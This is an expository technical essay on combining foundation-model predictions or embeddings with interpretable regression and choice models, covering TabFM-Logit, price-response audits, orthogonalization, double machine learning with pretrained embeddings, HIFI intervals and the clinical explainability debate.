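Both foundation models predict choices better than the logit. Wang and colleagues also test whether the models' predictions respond sensibly to price. They raise the price of one option by 1% of its observed range, rerun the model and record whether that option's predicted probability falls. A logit with a negative cost coefficient always passes. The test uses only a model's predictions, so it works on any model.

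On the wearables, Mitra's prediction moved in the right direction in 45.6% of cases and TabPFN's in 40.8%, both worse than chance. The tiny price steps might exaggerate the problem, but larger ones also gave wrong answers. When the first device's price rose by 10%, its predicted market share rose by 3.0 percentage points with Mitra and 4.4 with TabPFN. TabPFN did much better on Swissmetro, where its prediction moved in the right direction in 96.4% of cases.

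An earlier workshop version, *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason. If wealthy people make expensive trips and also have strong preferences about how to travel, a model can learn that high prices go with high demand. This explanation is plausible for the London trips, where Mitra passed the audit in only 50.8% of cases. It is less convincing for the wearables, because the survey design, not people's circumstances, determined the prices.

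Language models can fail similar audits. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) had them vote on a tax to pay for a watershed. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. At that amount, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes, and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time.

### Adding a correction to the utility

TabFM-Logit keeps the logit's utility and adds a correction:

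$$V_k = \beta^\top x_k + g_k(q)$$

Here $x_k$ contains the attributes of option $k$, and $q$ is the foundation model's list of probabilities for all the options. The correction $g$ is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and it outputs one number per option. If $q$ gives the train a high probability for some traveller, $g$ can raise the train's utility for that traveller.

Each cost or time coefficient takes the form $\beta = -e^{\theta}$, which is negative for any fitted value of $\theta$. A higher price therefore always lowers the utility when $q$ does not change.

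Wang and colleagues first set $g$ to zero and fit the coefficients, which gives an ordinary logit with sign constraints. They then freeze the coefficients and fit only $g$.

The second stage needs a value of $q$ for every training row. Wang and colleagues compute these values by cross-fitting, so the foundation model never has the label of the row it is predicting. If it did have the labels, a correction fitted to its predictions could give $q$ too much weight. Cross-fitting changed TabFM-Logit's test accuracy by at most 0.3 points, even though on Swissmetro Mitra was 87.3% accurate on rows whose labels it had received and 77.3% accurate with cross-fitting.

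### Why a fixed $q$ leaves the ratio unchanged

Suppose an analyst changes the fare or duration of a trip but keeps $q$ at its value for the original trip. The correction $g_k(q)$ is then a constant, and constants have no derivative:

$$\frac{\partial V_k/\partial\,\text{time}}{\partial V_k/\partial\,\text{cost}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{time}} + 0}{\beta_{\text{cost}} + 0} = \frac{\beta_{\text{time}}}{\beta_{\text{cost}}}$$

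By Proposition 1, the value of time is the same as in the plain logit, whatever the foundation model predicts or $g$ has learned. In the example above, a correction of +1 for the train would raise its probability from 0.24 to 0.47, but ten minutes would still be worth 15 francs.

The guarantee depends on how the analyst uses the model. If the foundation model runs again on the new fare, $q$ changes as well, and the derivative gains a term:

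$$\frac{\partial V_k}{\partial\,\text{cost}} = \beta_{\text{cost}} + \nabla g_k(q)^\top \frac{\partial q}{\partial\,\text{cost}}$$

The second term can have any size or sign. TabFM-Logit's score of 100% in the price audit therefore follows from the rule that $q$ stays fixed. The raw foundation models had to be rerun on every changed price, so they could have failed the audit.

### Why joint fitting loses the cost effect

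Fitting the coefficients and the correction together is simpler and makes predictions up to 1.4 points more accurate. However, the foundation model's inputs include price and travel time, so $q$ contains information about price, and part of the price effect can end up in $g$ instead of the coefficients.

Suppose three travellers choose between a train and a car that take the same time, and the car's utility is zero. Two sets of coefficients and corrections fit their choices equally well.

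| Train fare | $q$ for the train | Set A: −0.10 × fare + correction | Set B: −0.02 × fare + correction | Utility in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | −1.0 + 2.0 | −0.2 + 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | −2.0 + 2.0 | −0.4 + 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.2 | −3.0 + 2.0 | −0.6 − 0.4 | −1.0 |

Both sets predict probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so no amount of data on such trips could distinguish them. If the time coefficient is −0.05 per minute in both, the value of time is 30 francs an hour in set A and 150 in set B. Raising the second traveller's fare from 20 to 30 with $q$ fixed lowers the probability of taking the train to 0.27 in set A but only to 0.45 in set B.

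Proposition 2 states this in general. If some function $\kappa_k$ recovers the cost of option $k$ from $q$, then for any number $c$

$$(\beta_{\text{cost}} + c)\,\text{cost}_k + \big[g_k(q) - c\,\kappa_k(q)\big] = \beta_{\text{cost}}\,\text{cost}_k + g_k(q)$$

A flexible enough network can learn the part in brackets, so the data no longer identify the cost coefficient. A small penalty on large weights would select one solution, but not on the basis of how people react to prices. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, in a model where ecosystems release more carbon dioxide as the temperature rises. If the neural network also receives the temperature as an input, the network can absorb any share of the temperature's effect.

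When Wang and colleagues fit everything jointly, the cost coefficient shrank by a factor of 2.8 on the London trips, and by 3.3 (Mitra) and 4.3 (TabPFN) on Swissmetro. On the wearables it roughly doubled. The proposition does not explain this pattern well, because it assumes that $q$ determines the cost exactly. A random forest using $q$ explained 27% to 54% of the variation in travel costs, and 77% to 96% for the wearables, where the coefficient did not shrink. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the shrinkage as an illustration of the proposition, not as something it predicts.

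One of their baselines suggests a simpler reason for the coefficients to collapse. The feature-augmented logit replaces the network with a single term, $\alpha \log q_k$, and fits everything jointly. With $\alpha = 1$ and every other coefficient at zero, $P_k$ equals $q_k$, so the model copies the foundation model. If the foundation model predicts better than the logit, a joint fit tends to move toward copying it, whether or not $q$ reveals the cost. The typical cost coefficient fell to between 0% and 17% of the plain logit's. In 16 of 50 fits it reached zero, where the value of time is undefined. This baseline's coefficient collapsed on the wearables too, so it is still unclear why the coefficient doubled there with the network.

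Joint fitting is not always harmful. *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2018) introduced a forerunner, Learning-MNL, that also adds a neural network to a logit's utility. Its network never receives the variables with readable coefficients. In a simulation with true coefficients of −2 and 1, joint fitting recovered −1.95 and 1.0, and it predicted better than fitting the logit first and then freezing it. In another simulation, the average error in the ratio of two coefficients was 11% with separate inputs and 460% when the network received the same variables as the logit.

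Computing $q$ without the price and time columns would therefore be worth trying. A new fare could not change this $q$, so it would stay fixed without a rule to hold it. This version would probably be less accurate, and Wang and colleagues do not report testing it.

### Accuracy on new people

In Swissmetro, each person answered nine questions. If the rows are split at random, every person in the test set also appears in the training set, and a model can do well by recognizing people. Wang and colleagues therefore also made splits in which no person (or, in London, no household) appears in both sets. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly on those splits.

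| Model | Swissmetro, Mitra | Swissmetro, TabPFN | London, Mitra | Wearables, Mitra | Wearables, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 64.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Foundation model alone | 69.8 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| Feature-augmented logit | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| TabFM-Logit | 70.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Gain over plain logit (95% interval) | 5.7 (2.6–9.2) | 6.8 (3.7–10.1) | 1.5 (0.9–2.1) | 3.3 (1.4–5.2) | 3.6 (1.7–5.6) |

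The London data set is too large for TabPFN. TabFM-Logit beats the plain logit in every column and stays within about a point of the foundation model. With random splits, TabFM-Logit's gain on Swissmetro was 12.6 points with Mitra and 11.3 with TabPFN, but around half of that gain came from the same people appearing in both the training and test data.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, also found that knowing the person matters a lot when they applied TabPFN to yogurt purchases. Used directly, TabPFN did poorly because it treats each row as independent of the others. Most of the improvement came from encoding which consumer made each purchase. Their best version predicted better than the usual statistical method for modeling individual tastes and ran 16 times faster, but they still consider classical choice models essential for questions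 about price changes.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to improve the logit without losing its guarantees. In one, distillation, they fitted a logit to the foundation model's probabilities instead of to people's choices. The distilled logit's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the plain logit's, because its utility is still linear and cannot represent what the foundation model has learned.

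The other baseline, TasteNet, does not use a foundation model. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020) introduced it as a network that turns a person's characteristics into time and cost coefficients for that person, with constraints on their signs. On random splits of Swissmetro, TasteNet reached 70.2%, compared with 76.2% and 74.9% for TabFM-Logit. Random splits favour TabFM-Logit because its foundation model has the same person's other answers as input. TasteNet's gain over the logit on these splits, 6.6 points, is about the same as TabFM-Logit's gain on new people. TasteNet's gain might also shrink on new people, but there is no published comparison. In London, the two models were only half a point apart even on random splits.

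### Fixed and recomputed predictions

With $q$ fixed, the foundation model improves predictions of what people choose at existing prices, but not of how they would respond if prices changed. Wang and colleagues point this out, and they also measured what happens when $q$ can change with prices. The table shows the change in an option's predicted market share, in percentage points, when its cost rises by 10%, with Mitra as the foundation model.

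| Option with higher cost | Plain logit | TabFM-Logit, $q$ fixed | TabFM-Logit, $q$ recomputed | Mitra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss train | −0.41 | −0.20 | −1.38 | −1.89 |
| Swiss maglev | −1.56 | −0.95 | −5.99 | −6.33 |
| Swiss car | −1.10 | −0.65 | −1.66 | −1.27 |
| Driving in London | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.01 | +0.98 |
| First wearable device | −4.78 | −3.99 | −3.92 | +2.97 |

On the Swiss trips, recomputing $q$ makes the response several times larger and brings it close to Mitra's own. For driving in London, it also reproduces Mitra's mistake, and the predicted share rose in eight of ten repetitions. Recomputing $q$ also makes the value of time vary from trip to trip. It differs from the logit's value by 10% to 38% for a typical Swiss or London trip, and by more than a factor of ten for some trips.

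An analyst can also blend the fixed and recomputed versions of $q$ to get intermediate results. Wang and colleagues have no tested rule for choosing the blend, so they keep $q$ fixed. None of the data sets records what people did after a real price change, so the comparison shows how much the models' predictions differ but not which model is most accurate.

The second and third columns differ even though they use the same coefficients. In a logit, the effect of an option's price on its own probability is $\beta_{\text{cost}}P_k(1-P_k)$, which is largest when the probability is 0.5. The correction pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the predicted response falls to between 48% and 90% of the plain logit's. Proposition 1 guarantees only ratios and signs, so Wang and colleagues do not count this as a failure.

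Even so, it may well be an error. In another invented example, half of all travellers favour the train by 2 units of utility, the other half favour the car by 2, and the true cost coefficient is −1. At equal costs, the two groups take the train with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and a small fare increase lowers both at a rate of 0.105 per unit of cost. A plain logit that does not distinguish the groups predicts 0.5 for everyone. It matches the average response with a coefficient of about −0.42, because 0.42 × 0.25 is 0.105. If a correction then separates the groups perfectly but the coefficient stays frozen at −0.42, the predicted response drops to 0.42 × 0.105, or 0.044, less than half the true response.

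The cause is the scale factor that Bierlaire describes. Once the correction explains part of the variation in choices, all the coefficients should grow together, but freezing them prevents this. Multiplying the readable part by a single fitted number would let the coefficients grow and leave the value of time unchanged. But because $q$ contains price information, the fit might shrink that number instead. Until someone tests this, the plain logit is probably the safer guide to how much demand would change, at least where the correction is large.

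### Poor calibration on Swissmetro

TabFM-Logit's probabilities are poorly calibrated on Swissmetro. On random splits, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7.6 points with Mitra and 6.4 with TabPFN, compared with 4.3 for the plain logit. These are the gaps after recalibration with the best of three standard methods.

The recalibration was part of the problem because Wang and colleagues fitted it on the validation rows. They had not cross-fitted those rows, so the foundation models had received their labels. Mitra was 87.1% accurate on the validation rows but only 77.7% accurate on the test rows. Fitting a recalibration method to the higher validation accuracy makes the test predictions overconfident. The effect was clearest in Mitra's own predictions, where the gap grew from 2.4 points before recalibration to 9.4 after it.

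When Wang and colleagues instead fitted the recalibration on half of the test rows, TabFM-Logit's gap on the other half was 3.8 points with Mitra and 4.1 with TabPFN, slightly better than the logit's. Cross-fitting the validation rows too would presumably have avoided the problem. A user can also detect it without new labels by checking whether the foundation model is more confident on the validation rows than on new ones.

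### The first stage determines the value of time

TabFM-Logit preserves the plain logit's value of time even if that value is wrong. The logit is usually linear, and *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) points out that the analyst has to specify any curve or interaction in advance. Omitting one can distort the value of time, which is calculated from the ratio of the time and cost coefficients. In a simulation from the Learning-MNL paper with strong interactions among travellers' characteristics, the true ratio of the cost coefficient to the time coefficient was 2. Two plain logits estimated it at 2.50 and 2.81, and Learning-MNL estimated it at 1.96.

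Estimates from the Swissmetro survey vary about as much. The two figures for the Learning-MNL paper follow from its published coefficients.

| Model fitted to Swissmetro | Value of time, francs per hour |
|---|---|
| Plain logit, TabFM-Logit paper | 92 |
| Plain logit, workshop version | 80 |
| Plain logit, Learning-MNL paper | 116 |
| Learning-MNL | 64 |
| TasteNet, median person | 74 |
| TabFM-Logit with joint fitting | 66–74 |

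Some of the spread arises because the studies did not use exactly the same rows of data. In the workshop version, Wang and colleagues cite a published benchmark of 71 francs for these trips. The jointly fitted model, whose coefficients had collapsed, comes closer to this benchmark than the two-stage model does, which shows that an exactly preserved number can still be a poor estimate. The closer match doesn't justify joint fitting, because the jointly fitted result depends on the starting point.

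The London values of time changed much more between the workshop version and the later paper, from £1.76 to £19.80 an hour for public transport and from £18.30 to £39.00 for driving. The workshop version used 10,000 trips, but sampling error would explain only about £1 of the public transport difference, so the specification or the fitting probably changed too. Both versions preserve their logit's values exactly. The workshop version gives a benchmark of £5 to £20 for London commuters, which makes its public transport figure too low and the later driving figure too high.

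Two-stage fitting is safest when what the first stage omits is unrelated to price and time. *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems* (2023) hypothesizes that fitting the parts of such a model in sequence finds the true coefficients, given enough data, if the parts use separate and independent inputs. Travel data rarely meet that condition, since income affects both how people travel and what they pay. Wang and colleagues propose, as a next step, combining cross-fitting with orthogonalization, another way to protect coefficients, so that the foundation model could help estimate them.

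## Regression coefficients estimated alongside an image or text embedding

Statisticians developed orthogonalization for semi-structured regression. In this design, measured covariates such as age and blood pressure keep their own coefficients, and the embedding of a scan or a text enters as a separate term that nobody tries to read. For a patient with covariates $x$ and a scan $W$, whose embedding is $u(W)$, the model is

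$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, W]\big) = \beta_0 + \beta^\top x + \gamma^\top u(W)$$

The weights $\gamma$ have no more meaning than those of any linear probe, and a neural network can replace the weighted sum. The model is attractive because it gives a doctor an ordinary coefficient for age and a prediction that also uses the scan. However, the scan may also show how old the patient is, which makes the age coefficient harder to interpret.

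### How the scan can absorb the effect of age

If some weighted sum of the embedding equals age exactly, any part of the age effect can move into $\gamma$ without changing the predictions. The data therefore cannot determine the age coefficient, which is also why joint fitting failed in the choice models.

Real embeddings come close to this for some covariates. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) reports predicting patients' sex from chest X-ray embeddings with an AUROC of 0.979. A linear regression on another model's embeddings explained 53% of the variation in age.

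When the embedding only partly reveals a covariate such as age, least squares still gives a unique estimate of its coefficient. But it does so by comparing patients of different ages whose scans have the same embedding, and such pairs are scarce, so the estimate is imprecise. If a flexible network replaces the weighted sum of embedding features, the covariate's effect can be split between the two terms in almost any way. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, simulated data with known coefficients and gave the network the same covariates as the interpretable part. In most settings, the typical error in the coefficients was larger than their average size.

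### Projecting the embedding term off the covariates

The remedy of Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, is to remove from the embedding term everything that a linear combination of the covariates could reproduce. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per patient, a column of ones and a column for each covariate. Let $e$ contain the value of the embedding term for each patient. An ordinary regression of $e$ on $X$ gives the coefficients $\alpha = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top e$, which then move to the readable part:

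$$X\beta + e = X(\beta + \alpha) + (e - X\alpha)$$

The remainder $e - X\alpha$ is the part of $e$ that is orthogonal to every column of $X$. The column of ones also identifies the intercept, which is why *findr* (2026), a recent application to credit decisions, includes it.

In an invented example with four patients, age is measured in decades above or below 60, and blood pressure in steps of 20 above or below 140. The fitted model has an intercept of 0, a coefficient of 0.3 for age and one of 0.4 for blood pressure.

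| Age | Pressure | Embedding term before | Embedding term after | Total, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| +1 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +1.5 |

Regressing the third column on age and pressure gives an intercept of 0.2 and coefficients of 0.5 for age and −0.1 for pressure. Adding these to the original estimates gives an intercept of 0.2, an age coefficient of 0.8 and a pressure coefficient of 0.3. The first patient's total is −0.7 both before the change (−0.3 − 0.4 + 0.0) and after it (0.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2).

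Suppose another training run had produced an age coefficient of 0.8 and an embedding term of 0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The totals would be the same, so the coefficients after the projection would be too. This holds for all fits that make the same predictions.

Rügamer and colleagues originally built the projection into the network and applied it to each small batch of training rows. If a batch has fewer rows than $X$ has columns, those columns can usually reproduce any embedding term, so the projection deletes it. Rügamer therefore trains the network without the projection and applies it once at the end, using all the rows. On one benchmark, the average squared error was 113 when the projection was applied during training and 6 when it was applied afterwards, though the two versions did about equally well on two of the six benchmarks.

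### What the coefficient means afterwards

With squared error, a fully converged fit leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every covariate, so $X^\top(y - \hat y) = 0$. It follows that

$$\beta + \alpha = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \hat y = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

which is the regression of the outcome on the covariates alone. The hospital would have found the same 0.8 for age if it had never used the scans. They improve the predictions but have no influence on the coefficients.

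This equality doesn't hold for yes-or-no outcomes. On a table of stroke risk factors, *LiD-GLM* (2026) reports a coefficient for hypertension of 1.23 in a linear model and 1.80 in a model that includes a network and applies a projection after training. Several other coefficients grew by factors of about 1.3 to 1.8. The increases may come from the same scale factor as in the choice models, which grows when a model explains more of the variation.

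The projection assigns everything the covariates and the scan have in common to the covariates. Suppose that only calcium in the arteries causes a disease, that the scan shows the calcium, and that older people have more of it. The projected coefficient for age will be positive, although age makes no difference between two patients with the same amount of calcium. The coefficient is a sensible answer to whether older patients are at higher risk, but not to whether age matters once a doctor has seen the scan.

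The projection also removes only linear effects from the embedding term. If risk is high for the very young and the very old, the embedding term can still contain that U-shaped effect of age. Adding spline columns to $X$ moves such curves to the readable part. Rügamer warns that a plain projection then removes too much if the model's own curves were smoothed during fitting, and suggests smoothing the transferred part in the same way.

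### Apartment photographs and chest X-rays

Rügamer and colleagues used the full design to predict the prices of 3,504 Airbnb apartments in Munich. The model had interpretable terms for room type, beds, bedrooms, reviews and location, and a pretrained image network, ResNet-50, processed a photograph of each apartment. According to the fitted map, a central location could raise the price to 140% of a typical apartment's, and a location in the south could lower it to 60%. The photographs and descriptions added little to the predictions.

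Their architecture applies the projection only when a network receives the same columns as the readable part, so the photographs were exempt, even though a photograph can show how many beds a room has. The exemption can have done little harm here, because the term for the photographs was only slightly correlated with price, but it would be a mistake for a chest X-ray.

Weber and colleagues projected chest X-ray embeddings to remove the influence of age, sex and race, so these covariates had no separate terms. One of their three pretrained models turns an X-ray into 1,376 numbers. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers for 181,342 scans, then regressed its predicted log-odds on the patients' characteristics. For fluid around the lungs, the predicted odds were about 50% higher with each additional ten years of age. The predicted odds for Black patients were half those for white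 patients of the same age and sex.

After the projection, all these coefficients were exactly zero, with p-values of 1. The algebra guarantees this, because the test embeddings were projected off the same columns that were then used as regressors. The changes in AUROC are more informative. The AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while the average AUROC for diseases fell by only 1.39% from its original 0.789. But the test for sex used a linear classifier, so a more flexible one might still predict sex from the projected embeddings.

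Projecting test scans off their own covariates also makes each patient's result depend on who else is in the batch. With a single new patient, the projection would remove the entire embedding. Storing the regression coefficients from the training scans and using them to subtract the covariate effects from each test scan would avoid this.

### When the covariate is a treatment

The projection is misleading if doctors chose a treatment after looking at the scan. In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025), Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler investigate when a pretrained embedding can correct for such confounding. They mention a well-known study of kidney stones, in which stone size influenced both the treatment and its success.

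Suppose half of all patients have large stones. Surgeons operate on 80% of these patients and on 20% of the others. An operation adds 1 point to a recovery score and large stones subtract 2. Patients who had surgery then average −0.6 and the rest −0.4, because most patients with large stones had surgery. Orthogonalization would give an estimated effect of −0.2, the same as a regression that leaves out the scans.

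Double machine learning works in the opposite direction. It subtracts from the treatment what the scan predicts about the treatment, and from the outcome what the scan predicts about the outcome. If $\hat m(W)$ is the predicted chance of surgery and $\hat\ell(W)$ the predicted score, the effect is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i (T_i - \hat m(W_i))(y_i - \hat\ell(W_i))}{\sum_i (T_i - \hat m(W_i))^2}$$

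where $T_i$ is 1 for patients who had surgery. In the example, the scan predicts a score of −1.2 for large stones and 0.2 for small ones.

| Patient | Share | Treatment minus prediction | Score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stone, surgery | 40% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Large stone, no surgery | 10% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Small stone, surgery | 10% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Small stone, no surgery | 40% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

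The last two columns are equal in every row, so the estimate is 1, the true effect. In practice, both predictions need cross-fitting. Schulte and colleagues estimate the average effect using a related formula that allows the effect to differ between patients.

### Models that depend on the choice of axes

Both predictions come from regressions on an embedding with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Schulte and colleagues argue that there is no good justification for keeping only a few of these coordinates, as the lasso does, or for fitting a sum of curves with one curve per coordinate, though an analyst with few patients will be tempted to do one or the other.

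Pretraining determines an embedding only up to an invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can undo any such map. The map can rotate, stretch or shear the axes.

Take an embedding $(u_1, u_2)$ and rotate it to

$$v_1 = 0.8u_1 + 0.6u_2, \qquad v_2 = -0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$$

so that $u_1 = 0.8v_1 - 0.6v_2$. An outcome that depends on one coordinate in the first version depends on both in the second:

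$$5u_1 = 4v_1 - 3v_2$$

The lasso penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which is 5 in the first version and 7 in the second, so it can select different models from the same information. The squared penalty of ridge regression is 25 both times. An additive model fares no better than the lasso. The curve $u_1^2$ becomes

$$0.64v_1^2 + 0.36v_2^2 - 0.96v_1v_2$$

and no sum of separate curves can reproduce the product in the last term. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every invertible map destroys sparsity and additivity in this way.

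A lasso on a downloaded model's embedding assumes that the embedding's axes suit the outcome. Those axes may not be entirely arbitrary, because the network cannot necessarily produce every transformed version of the embedding. For example, if the last step before the embedding sets all negative numbers to zero, many rotations are impossible. Arbitrary axes are less of a concern for the lasso in HypotheSAEs, because sparsity helps to fix the axes of its dictionary.

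The problem also arises without embeddings. In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) recoded the control variables in three economic studies, for instance by choosing a different baseline category. Least-squares estimates did not change, but estimates from methods that assume sparsity moved by two standard errors or more. They recommend least squares unless there are nearly as many variables as observations.

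### When the adjustment is valid

The scan has to contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and the embedding has to preserve enough of it. The minimum requirement, for each treatment $t$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[y \mid T=t,\, u(W)]\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[y \mid T=t,\, W]\big]$$

which means that adjusting for the embedding gives the same average as adjusting for the scan itself. The embeddings that had lost small lesions in the study by Muthyala and colleagues would fail this condition if such lesions affected both the treatment and the outcome. Every kind of patient also needs some chance of receiving either treatment, since otherwise there is nobody to compare them with.

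The errors of both predictions must also shrink quickly as the number of patients $n$ grows, and any rate faster than $n^{-1/4}$ is enough. For a function with $s$ derivatives on $d$ inputs, the best possible rate in general is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is far too slow for 1,024 coordinates. Schulte and colleagues estimate that one model's chest X-ray embeddings vary in only about 12 independent directions, and invertible maps do not change that number. Even with 12, the function would need more than six derivatives. Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that it is built from simpler functions fed into one another, each with fewer inputs than twice its number of derivatives. For example, pieces with two derivatives and three inputs would qualify. Neural networks can exploit such a structure even if it is not specified in advance, but it is hard to check whether the structure exists.

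Tests of the theory used 50,000 film reviews, embedded with BERT, and 5,863 chest X-rays of children. The texts and images were real, but the treatments and outcomes were simulated, so the true effect was known. In the X-ray simulation, children with pneumonia were more likely to get the treatment and had worse outcomes.

On the reviews, double machine learning gave unbiased estimates and confidence intervals with good coverage when it used plain linear models. The estimates were strongly biased when it used the lasso or a random forest, whose trees split on one coordinate at a time. Results on the X-rays followed the same pattern. When the confounding depended on a more complicated function of the embedding, a neural network worked but a random forest did not.

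These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the axes were the cause. The lasso also shrinks its coefficients, which weakens the adjustment whatever the axes are. Ridge regression shrinks them too but is unaffected by rotation, so including it would have helped to separate the two explanations. The task was also fairly easy for linear models, since the confounder was the sentiment of a review or the presence of pneumonia, which a linear probe can usually detect.

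In another test with 500 X-rays, the pretrained embedding gave unbiased estimates, but a network trained from scratch did not. This is probably the best practical argument for using a pretrained model here.

### What the pretraining task leaves undetermined

Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, objects that Schulte and colleagues treat the embedding as if it had no estimation error and implicitly assume that it suits the new task. For linear models, Shimizu states the second assumption explicitly: the weights for the new task must be a combination of the weights that the network used for its pretraining task. Training a network to sort photographs into classes does not ensure that it preserves a direction that none of the classes depends on. In a simulation where the new task needed such a direction, the estimated effect shifted clearly away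 from the true value.

Shimizu also advises against the lasso and recommends ridge regression or a shallow network. Rotating the axes does not affect ridge regression, but stretching them does. In the example, halving the scale of $u_1$ would double its coefficient to 10 and raise the penalty from 25 to 100. The theory therefore limits how far the axes may be stretched.

Shimizu proposes checking the assumption by estimating the effect with several copies of the pretrained model that differ only in their random seed. If the estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the embedding is unsuitable. If they agree, it may still be unsuitable, because all the copies may have lost the same information. The test also requires several copies of one model. These exist for BERT and some image networks, but a commercial embedding service is unlikely to offer them.

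### Confidence intervals from HIFI

Double machine learning gives a confidence interval for one effect. In *HIFI*, Chen, Yu and Li (2026) instead construct intervals for the average outcome $\mathbb{E}[y \mid W]$ among all cases with a given image or text. Such an interval should narrow as data accumulate, unlike a range for one patient's outcome, which must also allow for individual variation.

Refitting a large network on hundreds of random samples of the data shows how much its predictions vary, but takes a great deal of computation. HIFI instead fine-tunes the network once on most of the data. It then keeps the result fixed and trains hundreds of small add-on modules on random samples of the remaining data, each to predict what the first stage missed. The spread of their predictions gives the interval. This used 80% to 92% less training computation than refitting on all the data.

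Chen and colleagues tested HIFI on simulated outcomes, with three image models and three language models. Each image showed a single geometric shape, and each text described how early a passenger arrived for a flight. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average, given as the range across the three models of each type. HulC is an existing method that trains models on separate parts of the data, and Bayesian-PEFT computes intervals from a probability distribution over the weights.

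| Method | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| HIFI, samples without replacement | 93.7–95.5% | 92.6–94.5% |
| HIFI, samples with replacement | 93.8–95.3% | 93.0–97.0% |
| HulC | 90.6–96.5% | 88.5–93.2% |
| Bayesian-PEFT | 76.4–99.3% | 59.8–99.8% |

HIFI's coverage stays closest to 95%, but its intervals can be too wide to be useful. For the texts, the outcome was a probability, and the average interval width ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model and the sampling method. An interval 0.52 wide might run from 0.24 to 0.76.

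HIFI also fine-tunes the network and has no readable terms, so it does not provide an interval for a coefficient. A coefficient describes a difference between predictions, such as those for two ages with the same scan. Separate intervals for the two predictions do not give an interval for their difference, because the errors in the predictions are related. If the model also received age as an input, each add-on module could predict at both ages, and the spread of the differences across modules would account for the related errors. Chen and colleagues evaluated intervals only for single inputs.

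## What a latent predictor explains and what it leaves unexplained

The coefficient on a latent predictor applies to a number that a network computed, rather than to a recorded quantity such as age. A user who asks why a hybrid made a prediction may therefore want to know any of three things.

| What the user may ask | In the heart-disease model | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the prediction depend on the score? | How much does a score of 0.9 for atrial fibrillation add to the log-odds of disease? | The curve for that score |
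| Does the score measure what its name says? | Do about 90% of patients with a score of 0.9 have atrial fibrillation? | Cardiologists' diagnoses of new patients |
| Which parts of the input produced the score? | Did the network respond to the uneven gaps between beats or to something else in the trace? | Experiments on the network, such as altering parts of the trace |

The transparent component shows only how the prediction depends on the scores. If someone swapped the names of two scores, every curve and prediction would stay the same, so the regression would not reveal the mistake.

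### Is a readable last step enough?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. A second model that explains a black box can't match it perfectly, or nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even an explanation that matches closely may rely on different inputs than the black box does. Heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical.

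The regression in a hybrid avoids these problems because it computes the prediction itself. But Rudin's argument also gives a reason to examine the regression's inputs. Her claim that readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes applies mainly to data with naturally meaningful features, and a network's scores may not be meaningful. She describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain type of machine. If such a network supplied a score for pneumonia, the curve on that score could look sensible even though the score partly reflected the type of machine.

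The opposing argument is that doctors already rely on measurements they can't explain. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder et al., 2024) presents both sides and notes that clinicians use laboratory tests and magnetic resonance imaging without fully understanding how they work. An intensive care doctor interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* says of anaesthesia monitors with patented algorithms, "We just get a number." On this view, a score for atrial fibrillation is one more test result, and a readable formula for combining test results is all a doctor normally has.

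*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on this dispute and found no consensus. Critics of the comparison with medicine reply that the results of a drug trial usually carry over to other hospitals, while a network can fail even in a neighboring building. During development, one system for detecting eye disease did better than specialists, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of its images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data without an explanation of the output, and that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a model will work elsewhere.

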